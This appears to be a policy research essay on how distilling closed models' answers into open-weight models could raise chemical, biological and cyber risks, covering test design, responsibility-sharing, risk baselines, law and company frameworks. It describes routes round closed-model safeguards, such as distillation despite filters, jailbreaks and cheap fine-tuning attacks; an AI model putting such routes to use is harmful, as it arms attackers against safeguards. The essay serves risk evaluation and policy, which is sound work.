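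Meta trained its open model Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its closed model Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the open model's chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Those ratings apply to the model as Meta trained it, but someone else could train it further on many more of Muse Spark's answers about biology. Meta is well placed to test this because it controls both models and needs nobody's permission.

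### Choosing the teacher

Nobody appears to have published a distillation test done as part of an open release. The chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues comes closest in method, but they tested models that were already public. A developer who wanted to adapt their method would first have to choose a teacher model.

Using the closed model as its provider serves it makes the test realistic, because its safeguards will block or degrade some answers, as they would for an outside attacker. A helpful-only teacher gives a better upper bound, because an attacker may find a jailbreak that the testers missed. The two teachers can give quite different results, as permitted and openly harmful answers did in the chemistry study. Testing with both and reporting the scores separately would show how much difference the closed provider's safeguards make.

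The developer also needs to know whether an attacker would need a closed model as a teacher. To find out, it has to train several versions of the new model with the same effort and test them in the same way.

| Model tested | What its score helps to show |
|---|---|
| New model with refusals removed | What the weights can already do |
| New model trained on its own answers | How much the training procedure adds by itself |
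| New model trained on the best open-weight teacher | What an attacker could achieve without a closed model |
| New model trained on a served closed model's permitted answers | What an outsider could achieve despite the safeguards |
| New model trained on a helpful-only closed model | An estimate of the upper limit with that teacher |
| An existing open model trained on the same permitted answers | How much the new release would add |

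Distilling the existing open model as well doubles some of the work, but it matters because two models that score about the same before distillation may learn very different amounts from it. Suppose a new model scores 40 and an older one 38, and after the same training on a closed model's answers they score 55 and 45. A comparison that only removed refusals would show a difference of 2 points, but after distillation the new model could give an attacker 10 points more than the older one. In the mathematics experiments, an older student ended up far behind a newer one of the same size after training on the same 817 examples, which suggests that such differences can be large.

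The developer should run the same tests on the helpful-only teacher to see how much room the student has to improve. A test is of little use if the two already score alike. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on the practical knowledge test. If distillation raised a student's score by 0.6 points there, its PGR would be 50%, even though the gain would mean almost nothing.

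### How much data, and when to stop

At the earlier price of $25 per million tokens, $1 million of the attacker budget OpenAI assumes would buy 40 billion tokens, twice the fine-tuning data for Lambert's Olmo 3. Account checks and the risk of detection would probably limit such an attacker long before the money ran out, so it makes sense to base the test on how much data different actors could collect. Sets of 1,000 and 10,000 answers would represent a small team, and a much larger set would represent a company.

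Testing several training set sizes also shows whether the student is still improving at the largest size, as it was on some of the chemistry tasks. If it is still gaining steadily, its score at that size is not an upper limit.

The time allowed for each task also matters. Yang and colleagues measured 43.3% for GLM 5.2 on CyberGym with one hour per task, while Z.ai reports 77.2% for the same model without a time limit. The tools also differed, so time may not explain the whole difference, but a patient attacker would use the setup that scored higher. A student model may also need reinforcement learning after distillation to show its full ability. OpenAI doesn't describe combining the two in its brief cyber experiment.

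Small tests can miss real improvements. If two models each answer $n$ independent questions and get a share $p$ right, the difference between their scores has to be roughly

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. OpenAI scored models on 52 questions in its new laboratory troubleshooting test. At a score of 50%, a difference of less than about 20 points could be chance. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, about 4 points would be enough. Comparing the models question by question can detect smaller gains, but a report of "no significant improvement" on a small test is still compatible with an improvement that matters.

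The developer should set the stopping rule before seeing any results. One sensible rule would be to end the test when the student crosses a danger threshold, when doubling the data adds less than a fixed number of points, or when the assumed attacker's budget runs out. Publishing the rule and threshold would address METR's complaint about OpenAI and make it harder for a developer under commercial pressure to stop just before an inconvenient result.

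Casper and colleagues warn that testing every kind of tampering would take too much computing, because results depend on the data, the training method and many settings. A distillation test will therefore always leave some routes untried, so the threshold needs a margin for them.

### Teachers that don't exist yet

A distillation test can only use today's teacher models, but the open weights will still be available when better teachers are released. Kaunismaa and colleagues' student model gained more with each new Anthropic or OpenAI release used as its teacher. A model that stays below a danger threshold after distillation today could therefore cross it next year if someone distills a better teacher into the same published weights.

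One way to estimate this risk is to train the same student on several generations of teachers. Suppose it scores 42, 46 and 50 with teachers released six months apart, and the threshold is 60. If the trend continued, the student would reach the threshold with a teacher released about 15 months after the last one. Three scores are too few for a reliable forecast, and a small student may stop improving because it can't make use of a stronger teacher. But a developer would still learn more from this rough estimate than from one test with one teacher.

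A company that also makes closed models can run a better test by using an unreleased model as the teacher. A model a few months from release shows directly what outsiders will soon have available. OpenAI may have had such models when it tested gpt-oss. Developers without such a model could ask a closed provider or a government institute to run the test.

The danger from later teachers also has a limit. AISI found that open models trail closed ones in cyber skill by only several months. By the time a much stronger closed teacher appears, attackers may have a newer open model that does better without distillation than the old one would with it, so the old weights would add little. This is less reassuring if open developers become more cautious, or if newer models leave out dangerous knowledge that an older model still has.

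Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer changes the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. A new teacher changes none of these, so their list would need to include new teachers as well. Repeating the test after release can't bring the weights back, but it could warn defenders, help closed providers decide which subjects to restrict, and inform the decision on the next model. It could also reveal when small increases have added up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single step looking alarming.

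Staged release allows some of this testing while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. In one stage of Thinking Machines' proposal, outsiders can fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor what they do and withdraw access. Outside researchers could use such a stage to try distillation with different teacher models. The two weeks between GLM-5.3's announcement and the release of its weights would be enough for a small training experiment, but probably not for experts to assess laboratory procedures.

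### Is the test worth doing?

The case for including distillation is that attackers could realistically use it. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI argues that tests of open models should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications. Training on a closed model's answers is feasible, and for many attackers it would be easier than the reinforcement learning OpenAI tested. Most harmful users may just download an uncensored model, but once one skilled team has published a dangerous version, they can download that too. The developer can't undo an open release, which justifies testing more methods of attack than it would for a closed model.

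Small developers could fairly object to the cost. Running Inkling's full-precision weights takes 8 or 16 high-end graphics processors, depending on the type, and training takes more. But supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand answers costs far less than the reinforcement learning OpenAI assumed, and a developer that has just built a frontier model already has suitable machines. Expert grading in biology may cost more than the training. Tse and colleagues propose lighter tests for models well below the frontier, and the same approach would make sense here.

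The test could also help attackers. They could steal the helpful-only teacher's answers or the resulting student, and a detailed report could show them which method works. OpenAI kept its modified weights private and described its methods only in broad terms. A developer can reduce the risk further by starting with harmless answers and tests that stand in for dangerous tasks, and leaving the more sensitive version to a secure institute. Some risk of theft remains, so it would be unwise for every developer to build its own dangerous student.

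Terms of service are a more awkward problem because they may forbid the developer of an open model to train on a competitor's answers, even for a safety test. CTF-Dojo avoided closed teachers for this reason. Closed providers could make an exception for testing or run the experiment themselves, but they compete with open models and would benefit commercially from results that made those models look dangerous. A body such as AISI or CAISI could run the experiment more credibly if providers gave it access to their helpful-only models. Until then, developers can use the best open-weight teacher to get a minimum estimate of how much skill distillation adds.

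The hardest objection to answer is that the test has no natural limit. With a strong enough teacher and enough data, almost any capable open model might become dangerous, so a strict test could block every release. Fixing the attacker's budget in advance solves this, though people will disagree about the right budget. The result might also depend more on the teacher than on the open model. Giving existing open models the same training helps with this problem. If they become just as dangerous as the new model, withholding it would prevent little harm, and the remaining question is whether the closed model's provider should still let it answer the questions used to train them.

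## Whether the risk belongs to the open release or the closed model

Suppose a small team distils a closed model's harmless answers into an open-weight model and publishes the result, and a stranger then uses it in an attack. The team and the attacker are the obvious people to blame, but they may be anonymous or out of reach. The dispute is mostly about the company that published the original weights and the company that sold the answers, which both made the attack easier without meaning to.

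### The case against each company

The main argument for holding the releaser responsible is that it can't withdraw or repair the model later, as a closed provider can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The release makes an open model's skill available without safeguards, wherever that skill came from.

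Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, accept part of this argument. They say an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can restrict its use.

The case against the closed provider is that its answers supply the skill the open model lacks, and that it can still act after the open model's weights are public. It also sees the requests and earns money from them. In the chemistry study, Claude gave the answers that improved the open models without refusing. But a provider often can't tell someone collecting training data from a chemistry student, and the collector may be breaking the provider's terms of use.

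Both companies could be responsible, since either might have prevented the attack. Possibly neither could have, because the team would have found another teacher or student model. Either way, what happened may be hard to trace. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also lists distributors and governments among those whose mistakes may contribute.

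### Dividing the gain

An example with invented scores on a dangerous task shows why the two companies could each blame the other.

| Open model | Without the closed teacher | With the closed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 40 |
| New | 30 | 60 |

Together, the new release and the teacher raise the score from 20 to 60. If we count the release first, it adds 10 points and the teacher adds the other 30. If we count the teacher first, each adds 20. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the possible orders:

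$$\text{release} = \frac{10 + 20}{2} = 15 \qquad \text{teacher} = \frac{30 + 20}{2} = 25$$

The order matters because the release and the teacher add more together than the sum of their separate gains. The release alone adds 10 points, the teacher alone adds 20, and another 10 appear only when someone uses both. The Shapley value splits those last 10 evenly between the two.

This division depends on who counts as a contributor. It leaves out the team that did the distilling, without which the teacher's answers would have had no effect on the open model. If we include the team as a third contributor, the same method gives the release, the teacher and the team 13.3 points each. The provider's share falls by almost half, although the provider did nothing differently. The developer of the old model gets no share, because the calculation starts from that model's 20 points.

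Scores also aren't the same as harm. If an attack becomes possible only at a score of 50, neither the release nor the teacher is enough alone, and removing either one prevents the attack. If they are the only contributors, each is half responsible for crossing the threshold.

More importantly, a company can contribute to a risk without being at fault. Responsibility also depends on what each company could have foreseen, how hard the harm would have been to prevent, and what good the release or the answers did. A provider that contributed 25 points by answering a thousand ordinary chemistry questions in good faith may have done nothing wrong, while a releaser that contributed 15 points may deserve more blame if it skipped obvious tests.

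### When another teacher or student would do

Open-weight teachers weaken the case against closed providers. If an open-weight teacher can already raise the old model to 36 and the new one to 54, the closed teacher adds only 4 points to the old model or 6 to the new one. Its average share falls from 25 to 5, and the new release's share rises from 15 to 19.

The published cyber studies are close to this situation, because open teachers supplied all the training runs in the three main experiments. The case against closed providers is stronger for skills that open models still lack. In July 2026, the joint UK AISI / CAISI evaluation found that the open-weight Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious level of exploit, on any of 41 browser flaws. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. There is still no comparison with open teachers for dangerous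 tasks in chemistry and biology.

A releaser can make the same argument about other students. If the new model reaches 60 and an existing open model would reach 58 with the same teacher, the release adds only 2 points. But this reasoning can excuse everyone. Suppose either of two closed models could raise the new model from 30 to 60. Withdrawing one changes nothing, so each provider can say that it adds no risk, yet withdrawing both would lower the score by 30 points. The Shapley value assigns 15 of those points to each. Substitutes limit what one company can achieve alone, so companies have a reason to act together, but this doesn't justify holding none of them responsible.

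### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

These arguments rely on marginal risk, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. The idea is sensible because a model that only repeats what anyone can already get easily adds little danger. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

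Comparing each release only with the last allows small increases to add up. Suppose a company may publish a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open one. Ten releases could each add 4 points and pass, although the last would be 40 points above the starting level. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the problem is particularly serious for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total increase becomes too high.

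Distillation can raise the baseline between releases. In the first example, once someone publishes the distilled model that scores 60, a later release that scores 62 adds only 2 points over that model, though it adds 42 over the original open model, which scored 20.

A fixed baseline avoids this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A company could report the increase in risk over each baseline. The increase over existing models indicates how much harm the company could prevent by withholding this release, and the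 increase over a fixed year shows how much risk has built up since then.

### How far open models trail in cyber

AISI has measured the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity by matching each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks.

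| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This estimate does not cover biology. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be a little shorter.

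AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. This helps only defenders who have that access and can act within a few months. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

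### Does distillation shorten the lag?

The measured lag already includes the effect of any distillation that open developers did before release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the Graphistry researchers are right, distillation may help explain why the lag has narrowed, but better training methods and more computing power could also narrow it.

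Other people can also distil a newer closed model into an open one after its release. If closed models improve at a steady rate and distillation recovers a share PGR of the gap, then roughly

$$\text{new lag} = (1 - \text{PGR}) \times \text{old lag} + \text{time to collect answers and train}$$

A PGR of 40% would cut a six-month lag to 3.6 months, plus perhaps a few weeks of work. This is only an illustration, because the 40% comes from written chemistry instructions. OpenAI's brief attempt to distil cyber skill into gpt-oss produced no gain, which would leave the lag unchanged.

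Kimi K3's results suggest that a closed provider's filters may limit which skills can be distilled from its models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model does well on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The article suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests. This explanation is plausible but untested, and hard skills may simply take longer to develop. GLM-5.3 did much better on the same test a month later. If The Decoder is right, filters on closed models help defenders keep their lead in the most dangerous skills, even if general skills can still be distilled.

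### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights can point out that, in the example above, the new open model scored 30 before anyone trained it on the closed model's answers, and that only the closed provider can stop selling those answers. It seems unfair to hold an open developer responsible for every teacher model that another company might build later.

They also point out that closed models are not secure. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service. Restricting open releases would not prevent this kind of attack.

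The benefits of open weights are large and widely shared. Tse and colleagues list independent checks of developers' claims, safety research that needs a model's internal states, versions for less common languages, and use in places where sensitive data must stay on site or the internet is unreliable. Open models also let smaller firms compete. Defenders can run and adapt them during an attack, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Tse and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

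For much of the world, the alternative to open weights is dependence on a few foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. Most countries can't train a leading model but can download and adapt one. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to informal channels and less regulated providers. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled processors in about eight months.

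A restriction in one country may also achieve little if developers elsewhere keep publishing. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that other countries won't follow American rules. This objection is strong against a ban by one government but weaker against safety tests or a short delay.

The evidence on displacement is also indirect. Chip smuggling shows that determined buyers get round controls, but not that a small team with a harmful purpose would find an equally capable model. Many of the benefits also don't require publishing every frontier model immediately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, and Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models in the middle of their risk scale. Hospitals and small countries could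 still use models somewhat behind the frontier. These limits would mainly hurt defenders and researchers who need the most capable weights immediately.

### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce that risk, even if the model has an open licence. Someone who modifies a model has far lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they must document only their changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission's guidelines also give the new provider the duties on systemic risk.

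Distillation like that in the chemistry study would fall far below that threshold. If an open model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of its training corresponds to 5 trillion. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens, which is 500,000 times fewer. Gomes describes a similar gap for fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which also takes very little computing.

The guidelines mention distillation when they explain how to count compute. A developer should include the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, even data it later discards, but can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. The calculation doesn't take into account what skill the teacher's answers pass on. In principle, the Commission could look beyond compute, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities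 or systemic risk, and the one-third rule is only an indicator. A small distillation that added a dangerous skill might meet that test while using too little compute to reach the one-third threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, dealt with distillation directly. It covered models that developers made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That threshold was far above the cost of any collection priced earlier. An amendment in March 2026 removed the provision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and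 its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A federal executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for identifying those with advanced cyber capabilities (CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*). The Next Web reports that the review doesn't cover open models so far. The government's measures against distillation mainly address the theft of American technology. Gomes's survey of legal remedies similarly links distillation to intellectual property liability, which protects the closed provider, and misuse to criminal and civil liability for foreseeable harm. A closed provider might therefore have a claim against an unauthorised distiller even if the student model is harmless, while the victims of an attack would still have to show who could have foreseen it.

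### What company frameworks count

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify when a model needs stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen took competitors' models into account in some way.

| Company | How other models can affect its decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
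| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's dangerous model lacks comparable ones, but must stay more protective and announce the change |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
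| Amazon | Considers uplift beyond public research and existing tools |

None of these provisions counts the skill that another model gains from training on the answers of a company's model. Meta's test fits distillation particularly poorly, because a release that becomes dangerous only with a teacher model may not "uniquely enable" anything if several teachers would work. Anthropic comes closest to counting this skill, with the distillation tests in its August 2026 risk report.

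Williams and colleagues also point out that lowering safeguards to match a competitor may raise the total risk even if the two models seem equally capable, because someone can combine them. Distillation could make this worse. A closed provider's answers might help turn an open model into a dangerous one without safeguards, and the provider could then cite that model as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A framework could prevent this by excluding from the baseline any model that learned substantially from the provider's outputs, though the provider would first have to identify those models.
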